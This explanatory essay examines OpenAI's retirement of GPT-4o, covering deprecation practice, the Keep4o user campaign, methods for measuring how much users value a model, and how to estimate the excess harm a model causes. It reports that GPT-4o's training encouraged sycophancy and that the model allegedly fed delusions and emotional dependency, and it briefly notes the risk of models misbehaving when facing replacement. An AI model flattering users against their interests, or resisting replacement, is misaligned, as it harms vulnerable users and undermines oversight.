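# Weighing a small, devoted group of users against population-wide evidence when an AI model is retired

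## How AI models are retired, and the case of GPT-4o

AI companies regularly retire older models. Most users hardly notice, because a newer model does the same jobs at least as well. A few care a great deal about the loss, because they have built their working habits, or part of their emotional life, around one model and the replacement does not feel the same to them. The decision to retire a model is even harder when evidence also links it to serious harm in some people. OpenAI faced both problems with GPT-4o, which it launched in 2024, withdrew and restored within days in August 2025, and removed from ChatGPT in February 2026.

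Drug regulators, voting theorists and moral philosophers have had to weigh a small, devoted group against evidence about a whole population. Their approaches are easier to apply here once we know what a company takes away when it retires a model.

### Models, apps and programming interfaces

A language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. Training sets these numbers, and a computer uses them to turn a user's text into a reply. Some developers publish the file, so anyone can download the model, modify it and run it on their own hardware. AI News contrasts these open-weight models with the leading models of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose weights never leave the companies' infrastructure. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it even if its developer retires it, an option that users of GPT-4o never had.

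OpenAI offers its models through ChatGPT, an app in which people type or talk to a model, and through an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send text to a model and receive the answer for a fee. In ChatGPT, OpenAI sets a default model, which answers unless the user picks another from a menu. In *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) wrote that many users stayed with GPT-4o, then the default, because of the menu's confusing list of names.

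One name can also cover a series of different models. For example, OpenAI uses the name "chat-latest" to give developers whatever model ChatGPT currently runs, and it regularly replaces that model, according to its *Changelog*. Developers who need a model's behaviour to stay the same use a snapshot, which is a dated version that doesn't change.

Retirement here means the end of users' access to a model in an app or an API, and deprecation means the announcement that this will happen. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page sets minimum notice periods for the API: six months for generally available models, three months for specialised variants, and as little as two weeks for previews. These periods can be shorter if safety or compliance concerns require it.

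Retiring a model does not destroy its weights. Anthropic promised in its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of every model it has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists, so that it could offer the models again.

### Why companies retire models

Companies retire models mainly to free up capacity. Anthropic explained in the same document that the cost and complexity of keeping models available rise roughly linearly with the number of models it serves. Each model needs its own testing and monitoring, and chips with its weights loaded and ready. On this account, keeping ten models available costs about ten times as much as keeping one, even if nine of them have few users. If two models cost the same to keep available and one has a thousandth of the other's users, it costs a thousand times as much per user.

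It is unclear how widely this argument applies. Anthropic published no figures, and part of the cost of running a model depends on traffic, because a company can serve a little-used model with fewer chips. The linear relation is a good argument against keeping every model forever but a weaker one against keeping any particular model. Anthropic has kept Claude Opus 3 available after retiring it.

Besides chips, an additional model in a consumer product requires more customer support, evaluation and safety monitoring, and it clutters the menu, as eWeek's *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and o4-Mini in ChatGPT* pointed out. When OpenAI told developers in 2026 that it would withdraw a long list of older models, it said the aim was to improve reliability and simplify model selection. One developer replied in the forum thread *Deprecation notice* that this was not a good enough reason to shut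 down models that people had depended on for years and had sometimes spent a great deal of time fine-tuning (training further for their own purposes).

Anthropic acknowledges that retiring a model is a loss for users who find it especially useful or compelling, even when newer models are more capable. It also lists the loss to researchers, the risk that models behave badly when they face replacement and, most speculatively, possible harm to the welfare of the models themselves.

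### GPT-4o from launch to removal

OpenAI launched GPT-4o as its new flagship on 13 May 2024. The "o" stands for "omni", because a single network handles text, images and sound. OpenAI made the model available to free users as well as subscribers, and offered it in the API at half the price of its predecessor (OpenAI, *Hello GPT-4o*, 2024). Wu counts 641 days between this launch and the model's retirement from ChatGPT (*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, 2026). It was the default for 451 of those days, longer than any other model except the original ChatGPT model.

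Part of GPT-4o's appeal came from how OpenAI trained it. According to a February 2026 Wall Street Journal report, republished by To Vima, researchers showed users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained updates to the model on the answers users preferred. People involved in this work credited the model with large jumps in ChatGPT's daily users. The same method probably encouraged sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew one update because it was too sycophantic and returned to the March version, which the Journal described as still sycophantic.

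On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and, without notice, retired GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT. Conversations begun with GPT-4o now opened in GPT-5, which was supposed to choose the right underlying model for each question so that users no longer had to pick one from a menu. Users objected at once. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes in which a user said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. Others complained about broken workflows.

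Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised within a day to restore GPT-4o for subscribers and to watch usage before deciding how long to support it. By 12 August it was back in the menu for all paying users. In a post that Willison reproduces, Altman said OpenAI would give "plenty of notice" if it ever deprecated the model. He also called the sudden removal a mistake and said people's attachment to particular models felt "different and stronger" than attachment to earlier technology. Platformer argued that users deserve at least several months to move from one model to another, except where there is a risk of catastrophic harm.

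In late October Altman took questions on a livestream, and questions about GPT-4o outnumbered all others. He called it "a model that some users really love" and said it was also "causing some users harm that they really didn't want". He said paying adults would keep access, at least for now. In November OpenAI announced that one version of GPT-4o would leave the API, but a spokesperson told VentureBeat that the company had set no date for removing the model from ChatGPT.

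About ten weeks later, on 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and it did so on that date. Business and education customers kept access until 3 April, but only inside custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that a customer has configured for a particular task. Everyone else's old conversations moved to newer models, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

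OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o from the API in stages. The table lists these stages alongside the model's two removals from ChatGPT. The API dates come from OpenAI's deprecation lists, in the August 2026 edition and the November edition.

| What users lost | Notice given | Access ends | Days of notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, first removal | None | 7 August 2025 | 0 |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, second removal | 29 January 2026 | 13 February 2026 | 15 |
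| "chatgpt-4o-latest" in the API | 18 November 2025 | 17 February 2026 | 91 |
| Snapshot of 13 May 2024 in the API | 22 April 2026 | 23 October 2026 | 184 |
| Snapshots of 6 August and 20 November 2024 in the API | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 92 |

Fifteen days does not seem like "plenty of notice" compared with either Platformer's several months or the six months that OpenAI promises developers. The notice in the last row is also shorter than the promised six months. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) notes that OpenAI gave no reason for the shorter period, and a complaint on OpenAI's developer forum describes a shutdown "without required notice".

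The third row probably mattered most to devoted users. Developers who used the name "chatgpt-4o-latest" got whichever version of GPT-4o ChatGPT was running at the time. Wu points out that OpenAI never issued the 2025 version as a dated snapshot, so anyone who moved to the API to keep GPT-4o found only versions from 2024 after 17 February. The GPT-4o that people had talked to through most of 2025 disappeared from both ChatGPT and the API within four days.

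### The Keep4o campaign

The users who organised against these changes call their movement Keep4o, after a hashtag on X. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), traces the movement's history. The largest petition dates from April 2025, before the first removal, and asks OpenAI to keep GPT-4o as an option in ChatGPT and the API. It had 23,930 signatures by 11 October 2026. Users had a new grievance in September 2025, when they noticed that ChatGPT was moving emotional conversations to a different model even though they had selected GPT-4o.

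After the January announcement, some campaigners began to ask for the model's weights. A petition of 2 February 2026 called on OpenAI to release them under a licence for non-commercial research. By October it had 472 signatures, about a fiftieth of the older petition's total. The comparison is rough because the older petition had a long head start, but it suggests that most supporters wanted to chat with the model again and had less use for weights that few of them could run. On 28 February, some thirty people held a vigil with several hundred paper cranes outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco. A press release from the #keep4o community demanded both restored access in ChatGPT and release of the weights for text, along with a public apology.

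In late July an Austrian digital rights organisation and its allies published a more precise request. They wanted the weights of the March 2025 version under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use, and argued that OpenAI had rated the model a low risk for cyberattacks, biological weapons and autonomous action. They did not mention that OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) rates the risk from persuasion as medium. Persuasion is the category closest to the harms that critics of GPT-4o describe. If OpenAI would not decide on release, the coalition wanted it to at least promise publicly not to delete the model. On 7 October a long-standing campaigner, BlueBeba, proposed that OpenAI adopt an archive policy for all its retired models and publish GPT-4o's finished weights without any of the data or methods behind them.

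量子位 reports that OpenAI has not responded to the campaign, and describes the campaign's demands as shrinking. They have shrunk in terms of running costs, since OpenAI would not have to serve a model whose weights it had published. But publication is the largest demand in terms of control, because OpenAI could never withdraw the weights or make sure that people who ran the model kept any safeguards. A promise not to delete the weights would leave OpenAI's options open and cost little. Anthropic described its own promise to preserve weights as "a small and low-cost first step".

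### Published and reported reasons

In its January announcement, which did not mention harm, OpenAI (2026) gave two reasons for the retirement. First, it had used feedback from GPT-4o's users to improve the model's successors, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which offered better support for creative work and let users adjust warmth and enthusiasm. (OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March, less than a month after GPT-4o.) Second, only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. OpenAI added that retiring old models let it concentrate on the ones most people use.

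The Journal's report in To Vima adds a third reason. People briefed on the decision said that OpenAI officials had also argued in internal meetings that the model's potential for harmful outcomes was hard to contain, and had preferred to push users towards safer alternatives. These sources are anonymous and describe harm as only part of the motive, but their account fits what OpenAI had already said in public. In August 2025 the company acknowledged that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency, and Altman's October remark went further. However, OpenAI left versions of GPT-4o in the API for most of another year, which would be odd if danger had been the decisive reason. It may have thought the risk lower among developers than among people confiding in a chatbot. It seems likely that low use and harm both influenced the decision, but outsiders cannot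 determine how much each counted.

Low use and harm, as reasons to retire a model, call for different replies. If too few people use a model to justify its upkeep, devoted users can offer to pay more, but that wouldn't reduce any harm it does. Low use also weakens the safety argument, because a model with few users does less good by staying available and, other things equal, less damage as well.

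### Who has something at stake

Two small groups have a great deal to lose. One is the attached minority, the users for whom the retirement of this particular model would be a serious personal loss. Brandon Estrella, a 42-year-old marketer in Arizona, told the Journal that GPT-4o had talked him out of a suicide attempt and later helped him manage chronic pain and repair his relationship with his parents. The other group is the people the model has harmed or would harm if it stayed. Doctors have linked GPT-4o to psychotic delusions, and the mother of a man who killed himself, or of a victim in a similar case, may blame the death on the same warmth that attached users value.

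One mother alleges in a lawsuit that GPT-4o coached her son towards suicide. At least one lawsuit against OpenAI concerns a user who killed someone else, so some of the people allegedly harmed never used the model.

Each of the other users has little at stake, but there are many of them. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in August 2025, and for nearly all of them the benefit of retiring GPT-4o is a shorter menu of models and perhaps slightly faster improvement of the model they already use.

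The two small groups may overlap. According to the Journal's report in To Vima, the model's popularity and its potential for harm both seem to come from its tendency to build emotional connections by mirroring and encouraging users. Etienne Brisson, who founded a support group for people affected by chatbot-related delusions, says that many are "still in their delusion". Someone in that state might well sign a petition to keep the model. Retirement could also do harm. Anina Lampret, a former family therapist and devoted user, fears that losing GPT-4o could lead some people to suicide.

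The kind of decision OpenAI faced depends on how much the groups overlap. If they are separate, keeping the model protects some people while harming others, and the company has to weigh one group's losses against the other's. If they are largely the same people, the company has to decide whether to override what its users want for the sake of their wellbeing.

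## Measuring how many people use a model and how much it matters to them

The harm from retiring a model depends on how many people lose something they wanted and how much each of them loses. OpenAI has published one number relevant to how many people are affected. Nobody has yet used a representative sample of GPT-4o's users to measure how much each person loses. We know about those losses only from people who chose to post, sign a petition or answer a survey.

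### The 0.1% figure and its denominator

The 0.1% daily figure that OpenAI gave in January 2026 is a usage share, the fraction of a service's users who choose a given model in a given period. OpenAI did not state the denominator, but the natural reading is that one in a thousand people who open ChatGPT on a typical day picks GPT-4o.

Many news reports converted the 0.1% figure to 800,000 people by applying it to ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users. Fewer people use ChatGPT on any single day, so this calculation overstates how many chose GPT-4o on a given day, unless OpenAI also divided daily choosers by weekly users, which would be an odd way to report a share. Fortune (2026) used an estimate of 100 million daily users and got about 100,000 people.

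Fortune's number may be too low. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone*, from February 2026, gives more than 900 million weekly users. If ChatGPT had only 100 million daily users, about one in nine weekly users would open it on a given day. If half did, the same 0.1% would be about 450,000 people.

Even an exact daily count would not show how many people use a model. Suppose 400,000 people choose GPT-4o on a typical day. They could be the same 400,000 people every day, many of whom probably care a great deal about the model, or they could be part of a group of 2.8 million who each use it one day a week, most of them casually. OpenAI could settle this from its logs, for example by publishing how many people chose GPT-4o on at least 20 days of the previous month, but it has not done so.

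### Why the share understates demand

Most ChatGPT users could not choose GPT-4o in January 2026, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying customers. By February 2026 OpenAI had more than 50 million consumer subscribers and more than 9 million paying business users, together roughly 6.5% of its weekly users. If paying and free users were equally likely to use ChatGPT on a given day, 0.1% of all users would be about 1.5% of those who could choose GPT-4o.

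That is a rough estimate. Subscribers probably use ChatGPT on more days than free users do, which would bring the share among them below 1.5%. But some business users had no real option either, because older models appear in an organisation's menu only if an administrator turns them on, according to OpenAI's *Legacy model access for Business, Enterprise, and Edu users*. The share among people who could choose was almost certainly higher than 0.1% but still small.

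Usage share also depends on which model is the default. Until August 2025 the default was GPT-4o, so people who never chose a model used it. After that the default was GPT-5 and then its successors, and anyone who wanted GPT-4o had to look for it. GPT-4o's large share in July 2025 therefore overstates how many people preferred it, and its tiny share six months later understates that number. OpenAI said in January 2026 that the vast majority of usage had moved to GPT-5.2, but its own default settings caused part of that shift.

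The automatic switching of emotional conversations to other models also complicates the count. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that the switching happened message by message. If OpenAI counted menu selections, it counted users as choosing GPT-4o even when another model answered them. If it counted the messages that GPT-4o answered, it left out some of the conversations that attached users cared about most.

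Switching also gave users less reason to select the model. In the *GPT 4o Accessibility Impacts Report*, a survey from December 2025, 97% of GPT-4o users who had left ChatGPT gave the switching as a reason, and 80% called it the main one. But the survey circulated under the #keep4o hashtag and in a Reddit forum for complaints about ChatGPT, where people angry about switching were especially likely to see it, so we can't use its percentages to estimate how many users left for this reason.

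However, Altman's statement that OpenAI would watch usage gave devoted users a reason to raise the count by opening GPT-4o daily, whether or not they needed it.

Even if OpenAI corrected for all of this, the share would still count each person once, however much they cared. A share of 0.1% could mean that every remaining user is indifferent to the loss or that all of them are grieving. Preference intensity, meaning how much a person cares which option is chosen, has to be measured differently. If anything, a falling share is a weak sign that intensity among the remaining users is rising, because indifferent people drift to the default and those who stay have taken some trouble to do so.

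### What campaigners wrote

Two studies use posts on X to examine what GPT-4o meant to the people who protested. For the first, *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) collected every English-language post with the hashtag #keep4o between 6 and 14 August 2025, the days around the model's first removal and its restoration. There were 1,482 posts from 381 accounts. Two researchers read them all, drew up ten categories and independently marked which categories applied to each post.

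About 27% of the posts showed relational attachment, in which the writer treats the model as a companion or friend. About 13% showed instrumental dependency, in which the writer has built work or creative habits around it. These figures include the 6% of posts that showed both. One user, whose companion was named Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." A creative professional described the model as a business partner lost without notice.

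The percentages make the line between instrumental dependency and relational attachment look clearer than it is. Lai classes a one-sided emotional bond with the model as instrumental dependency in the codebook but as relational attachment in the findings. Also, 59% of the posts fitted none of the ten categories.

Lai also asked why private losses turned into a public campaign. A word-matching program scored each post from 0 to 3 for how strongly it described a loss of choice, and separately flagged language about rights, consent and having a say. This rights language appeared in 14.9% of posts that scored 0 or 1, 14.6% of those that scored 2, and 51.6% of those that scored 3, which used coercive words such as "forced" or "imposed". Language about friendship and grief showed no such pattern.

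This fits the idea that people resist a loss more when someone imposes it on them, but the top group contains only 31 posts, 16 of which used rights language. If the posts are independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 68%, but they may not be, since one person could have written several. Lai calls the result suggestive. Also, people who write that a company forced something on them would probably often mention their rights.

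The same problem affects the other percentages. Ten accounts wrote 28.1% of the posts, and one account wrote 79, while more than half of the accounts posted once. So 27% of posts could correspond to a much larger or smaller percentage of people. The restriction to English may matter too. *The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) compared 150 posts and comments from the first 48 hours and found expressions of attachment in 78% of those in Japanese and 38% of those in English. Naito attributes the gap to culture, but it could also reflect who happened to be posting in each language, since the sample had 74 Japanese and 76 English items, mostly from one platform.

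Wu's dataset is far larger, with 61,846 original posts from 6,270 accounts in 38 languages between August 2025 and March 2026. Because there were too many posts to read by hand, Wu wrote a codebook and used an OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, to sort them. The model labeled 57,419 posts as clear enough to classify. About 40% of these gave an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o or for objecting to the changes, and each post could count under at most two reasons.

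| Reason for keeping GPT-4o or objecting to changes | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 36.7% |
| Style and quality of its replies | 30.6% |
| Users' rights and the legitimacy of the decision | 29.2% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28.2% |
| Public value and social ethics | 25.2% |
| Personalised support and a shared working history | 11.4% |

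Relationships are the most common reason, but only narrowly, and over half of these posts gave some reason to do with rights, ethics or the lack of a substitute. Relationships, in the top row, account for about 15% of all the classifiable posts, well below Lai's 27%. The two figures measure different things, since Lai counted any sign of attachment and Wu counted attachment only when the writer used it as an argument.

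Wu separately coded what people asked for and found at least one explicit demand in about 48% of the classifiable posts. In 46% of these, users wanted OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, and in 42% they wanted access to GPT-4o restored or maintained. In about a fifth, users objected to interventions in the model's behaviour, such as switching, and in a similar share they asked for more control over which model they used. Demands for an end to stigma, for recognition of users' or AI systems' rights and welfare, and for a fairer transition each appeared in 12% or 13%. Users asked for long-term preservation or independent use of the model in only 3.5%, and for compensation or some other specific redress in 1.1%.

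Posts that made only other demands outnumbered those that asked only for access to the model. A company that wants to satisfy its critics can address some of their grievances, such as short notice or a lack of explanation, without keeping the model. But someone who demands an explanation may have given up on getting the model back, so the counts do not show what people want most.

Wu has so far checked the coding of reasons but not the coding of demands. Five language models and one human recoded a sample of 200 posts, and Wu measured their agreement with kappa, which is 0 when coders agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa ranged from 0.64 to 0.76 among the five models for the six reasons in the table. Between the human and the majority of the models, it ranged from 0.52 for personalised support to 0.80 for the lack of an alternative. That is enough agreement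 to trust the broad picture, but not to rank reasons that lie a few points apart. Wu describes all these results as interim.

A larger sample does not correct for self-selection, the tendency of people who feel strongly to be the ones who speak. Even on Fortune's low estimate of GPT-4o's daily users, Wu's 6,270 accounts would be about 6% of them, and some may belong to sympathisers who never used the model much. The average poster is almost certainly more attached to the model than the average user. But the posts may also leave out some of the most attached users, because someone who regards a chatbot as a partner and expects ridicule for it has good reason to keep quiet. We therefore can't use the posts to estimate how many users are strongly attached.

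### Grief over companion apps

Posts written during a campaign are meant to persuade, so better evidence on how badly people take such a loss comes from companion apps, which are designed to act as a friend or partner. In 2023, the companion app Soulmate gave users a few days' warning that it was closing. The communication researcher Jaime Banks obtained ethics approval within about 24 hours, according to Scientific American, and collected written answers from 58 users in the days before and after the shutdown (*Deletion, departure, death*, 2024). Most described the loss as a death, some metaphorically and some literally. Most also coped by saving their companion's persona to recreate it on another service.

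Syracuse University, where Banks works, reports that a few users told Banks they were only disappointed, while others were deeply distraught. A sample of 58 volunteers is not enough to estimate what fraction of Soulmate's users fell into each group. The study does show that some users felt deep grief, and that they expressed it when answering a researcher's questions, with no petition to promote.

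De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, asked 120 users of the companion app Replika to imagine losing several things for good and to rate how much they would mourn each one on a scale of 0 to 100. Replika averaged 64, compared with 75 for a pet and 47 for a favourite brand. It also scored higher than the users' favourite app, car, voice assistant and game character.

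The same people also rated how disappointed they would be, and Replika and their favourite app both scored 75. Disappointment ratings alone would not have shown what was unusual about Replika. A company that measures attachment with an ordinary customer satisfaction score could miss a similar difference.

These users came from Replika's official Reddit and Discord communities, which presumably attract its keenest customers. A later experiment by De Freitas and colleagues used a broader sample of 320 users of various companion apps, recruited from a survey panel. Most did not pay for a subscription. Their mourning score averaged 51 when they imagined an update that made their companion cold towards them, and 8 when they imagined one that changed nothing. The score for the cold update fell to 39 when they had the option to return to the old version. Mourning is therefore not confined to fan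 forums, although people may misjudge how they would feel about a loss they have only imagined.

Replika users also experienced a real loss in February 2023, when the company removed erotic roleplay without warning. Many felt that their companion's personality had changed. The researchers compared 3,072 Reddit posts from before the update with 9,721 from the weeks after it. Posts that mentioned mental health problems rose from 4 (0.13%) to 63 (0.65%). The increase is statistically clear, but it amounts to a few dozen posts in a community of thousands. It could also reflect a change in who was posting, since the number of posts per day quadrupled.

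*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to 30 disruptions on 19 platforms, including ChatGPT. On average, expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts on Reddit rose as soon as a disruption began. Several of these rose more when users lost more of what had sustained the relationship.

Their average includes every event in which users lost their companion entirely, but other changes only if a negative reaction had already been documented. It is therefore a reasonable guide to what happens when users are upset, though a poor one to how often changes upset them. It also describes forums as a whole, so a rise in distress could come from a few people who post a lot.

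GPT-4o falls somewhere between Replika and an ordinary app, since some people used it as a companion and others used it to write marketing copy. The companion studies make it plausible that some users grieved when they lost the model, but they can't show what fraction did.

### Petitions and cancellations

A petition is the easiest way to measure support for a model. More than 21,000 people had signed the main one for GPT-4o by the time OpenAI removed it, according to Entrepreneur. That would be a fifth of daily users on Fortune's estimate and under 3% on the figure of 800,000, so the proportion who signed is unknown. Signing is free and takes a minute, so wealth hardly distorts the total, but people can easily exaggerate how much they care. Someone who would mildly prefer to keep the model counts the same as someone who dreads losing it. People who are indifferent to the retirement or approve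 of it can't register that on a petition.

Cancelling a subscription is harder to fake than signing a petition because the subscriber gives up the service, although threatening to cancel takes no more effort than signing. But a cancellation shows only that the remaining service is worth less to the subscriber than its price, not how much they valued the retired model. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month and values GPT-4o at $500 a month and the rest of ChatGPT at $25. She loses a great deal when GPT-4o is retired, but she keeps her subscription because the rest is still worth more than $20. Another subscriber, who values GPT-4o at $2 and the rest at $19, loses almost nothing and cancels.

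Cancellations are also an uneven measure, because $20 matters much more to some people than to others and free users have no subscription to cancel. Complaints about money are even weaker evidence. De Freitas and colleagues found that the number of posts containing the word "refund" rose from 3 to 321 after the Replika update, but people can write the word without giving up the service.

### Willingness to pay and to accept

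Economists usually measure how much something matters to a person by asking what they would give up for it. Willingness to pay is the most a person would pay to keep something. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o as It Consolidates ChatGPT Models* quotes a user who suggested a crude version of this measure, proposing that OpenAI charge $10,000 a month for GPT-4o and "See how bad people need it."

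The amount people would pay to keep a model would mostly reflect how rich they are. Suppose two people would each give up 2% of their annual income to keep it. If one earns $20,000 and the other $200,000, they would pay $400 and $4,000. Adding up the dollars counts the second person's attachment ten times as heavily, although both would give up the same share of their income.

Hypothetical questions also invite strategic answers. People who never expect to pay can name a huge sum to save the model, and people who suspect that their answers will set the price can name a small one. The standard remedy is for experimenters to ask each participant for the highest price they would pay, then draw a price at random. If the drawn price is no higher than the stated one, the participant pays the drawn price and keeps access. Otherwise, they pay nothing and lose access. Participants do best by answering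 honestly, because if they overstate, they risk paying more than the model is worth to them, and if they understate, they risk losing it at a price they would gladly have paid.

Willingness to accept is the least compensation for which a person would give something up. Income doesn't limit it, although people who badly need money still tend to settle for less. It is usually higher than willingness to pay, partly because of the endowment effect, the tendency to value a thing more once we have it. In experiments that Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler published in 1990, people who had just received a mug typically wanted about twice as much to sell it as others would pay for one. The gap tends to be wider for things with no close substitute, and many attached users describe GPT-4o that way.

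Choosing between the two measures is partly an ethical decision. Asking what users would pay to keep a model assumes that the company is entitled to withdraw it, while asking what they would accept to give it up assumes that they are entitled to keep it. Altman's promise to give GPT-4o's users plenty of notice was much weaker than a promise to keep the model, but subscribers had paid for a service that included it.

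Some people will also refuse to name a price because they think it is wrong to put one on a relationship. Hardly anyone in Wu's data asked for compensation. This may be because few thought of it or few expected to get it, but it suggests that many campaigners would see a survey about dollar amounts as irrelevant. If a researcher drops these refusals, the most attached people disappear from the results, but if the researcher treats them as infinite values, a handful of people will outweigh everyone else.

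Choice experiments are easier to answer than questions that ask people to name a figure. The researcher offers each person a fixed sum to go without a service for a set time, varies the sum at random between people, and records who accepts. Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers valued Facebook this way in 2019, and some of their participants actually had to leave it for a month to collect the money. If half of the people offered $50 accept, the median value of a month's access is about $50. Real consequences discourage exaggeration, but wealth and the endowment effect still influence the answers, and going without something for a month is not the same as losing it permanently. Voting rules that give people a limited number of votes to distribute can also measure how strongly they care, and a later section covers them.

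### A study that would measure intensity

None of these instruments works with a sample of volunteers, and an outside researcher studying GPT-4o would have struggled to get any other kind of sample. If 0.1% of ChatGPT's daily users chose GPT-4o, a survey firm that reached 10,000 daily users could expect to find ten who had chosen it that day. OpenAI could have drawn a random sample from its own records. A company that plans to retire a model could run such a study before it announces anything, when users are not campaigning to keep the model and have less reason to exaggerate.

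The sample should come from everyone who chose the model at least once in the past three months. It might include 2,000 people who used it on one or two days a month, 2,000 who used it more often but on no more than half of the days, and 2,000 who used it on more than half. This would provide enough heavy users to study, and weighting each group by its true size would keep them from dominating the totals. A second sample should cover people who used the model regularly until they lost access to it, as GPT-4o's free users did in August 2025. The invitation should offer everyone the same payment and not mention retirement. The company also has usage records for people who decline, so it can check whether those who took part were unusually devoted.

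Each participant in the main sample would be offered one of six sums between $10 and $1,000, chosen at random, to go without the model for a month while keeping all other models. The company would carry out a random tenth of the accepted offers, so that every answer might have consequences. With 1,000 people per sum, the acceptance rate at each sum would be accurate to within about three percentage points, or somewhat less accurate after weighting. People in a separate sample would state what they would pay, under the random-price procedure. Publishing both results would show how much they depend on the question asked.

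To limit the distortion from wealth, the study should record participants' income and report results by income group. It could also offer trades that involve no money, such as keeping the old model in exchange for a smaller allowance of messages to newer ones. Direct questions would help to interpret these choices. Ru (2026) points out in *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* that a person can like a service without caring about any particular instance of it. The study could therefore ask participants whether a successor with the same tone and memories would seem to them the same companion, a good replacement or neither. It could also ask them to rate the loss against other losses in their lives, as Replika's users did.

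Follow-up surveys after a week, a month and three months would compare people who agreed to give up the model and lost it with people who agreed but, by chance, kept it. Any difference in wellbeing would be an effect of losing the model, which no study of posts can isolate.

The experiment would reveal least about the people researchers most need to understand. Someone who turns down $1,000 keeps the model, so researchers would learn only that a month's access is worth more than that to them, not how they would fare without it. A responsible researcher also couldn't pay someone with recent suicidal thoughts to give up something they rely on. Researchers could count and interview people in both groups. If the company went ahead with the retirement, it would have to follow these people afterwards, with help available, to find out how much losing the model had harmed them.

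## Estimating the harm a model does across its users

A company that knew how much its users would lose would still need to know how much harm it could prevent by taking the model away. That quantity is the excess harm, meaning harm that occurs with a model and would not have occurred with its replacement. If N people would otherwise keep using the old model, then over a given period:

excess harm = N × (rate of harm with the old model − rate of harm with the replacement)

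Suppose 400,000 people would use the old model for another year if it weren't retired, and 5 in every 10,000 of them would come to serious harm in that time. If they used the replacement instead, 3 in every 10,000 would. Retirement would then prevent 80 cases, the difference between 200 and 120. Counting all 200 as prevented would make the benefit look two and a half times as large as it is. If the replacement were worse than the old model, retirement would increase the number of cases.

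Nobody has published either rate for GPT-4o. The public evidence consists of OpenAI's counts of users in distress, tests of how different models answer such users, one randomised trial and a few hundred individual cases.

### Counting users in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week, about 0.07% of ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI tracks this last group under "emotional reliance", its term for attachment that may displace relationships, wellbeing or obligations. With 800 million weekly users, the three shares come to roughly 560,000, 1.2 million and 1.2 million people, and some people fall into more than one group.

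Events this rare are hard to count. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. It does not give its own detector's error rates, and without them the published figure of 0.07% is consistent with very different numbers of people in trouble. Suppose the detector flags 700 of a million users. If it never raises a false alarm but misses half of the real cases, 1,400 people are in trouble. If it catches 80% of real cases but wrongly flags one healthy user in 2,000, about 500 of the 700 flags are false and only about 250 people are in trouble.

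You also can't convert a weekly share into a yearly one without knowing whether it counts the same people each week. If the same 0.15% of users showed signs of suicidal planning every week, the yearly share would be 0.15%. If they were different people each week, it would be nearly 8%.

Even a perfect count would measure only how common a problem is among users, and many of these people would have been in trouble without ChatGPT. In US government surveys, roughly 1.5% of adults say they made a suicide plan in the past year. The share planning suicide in any given week would be about 0.03% if each of them planned for only one week, and 1.5% if they all planned throughout the year. OpenAI's 0.15% lies between the two, so it is compatible with ChatGPT having no effect on suicidal planning. It is also compatible with a large effect, because ChatGPT's users are not a representative sample of US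 adults and many people planning suicide would never mention it to a chatbot.

Some of the conversations in the count may have gone well. Brandon Estrella, the marketer who credits GPT-4o with talking him out of a suicide attempt, probably had the kind of conversation that OpenAI's detector is meant to find.

The estimates also do not describe GPT-4o. By October 2025, GPT-5 had been the default for over two months, and OpenAI was moving sensitive conversations from other models to ones it considered safer. The company did not publish the same three percentages separately for people who chose GPT-4o, though it could have.

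### How the models answer people in distress

OpenAI asked psychiatrists and psychologists to rate more than 1,800 responses to difficult conversations, and they found fewer undesired answers from the October version of GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. The table shows their findings alongside the results of OpenAI's automated test of how often two versions of GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted.

| Type of conversation | Reduction in undesired answers, GPT-5 against GPT-4o | Answers rated | Automated score, GPT-5 in August and October |
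|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and related symptoms | 39% | 677 | 27%, then 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 52% | 630 | 77%, then 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 42% | 507 | 50%, then 97% |

The clinicians agreed with one another 71–77% of the time on whether an answer was desirable. If half the answers were undesirable, chance agreement would be 50%, and these rates would correspond to a kappa of about 0.42 to 0.54, which is moderate. Random disagreement usually makes a real difference between models look smaller, so it is not a reason to dismiss the result. It would be more worrying if the clinicians could tell which model had written an answer, and OpenAI does not say whether it hid this from them.

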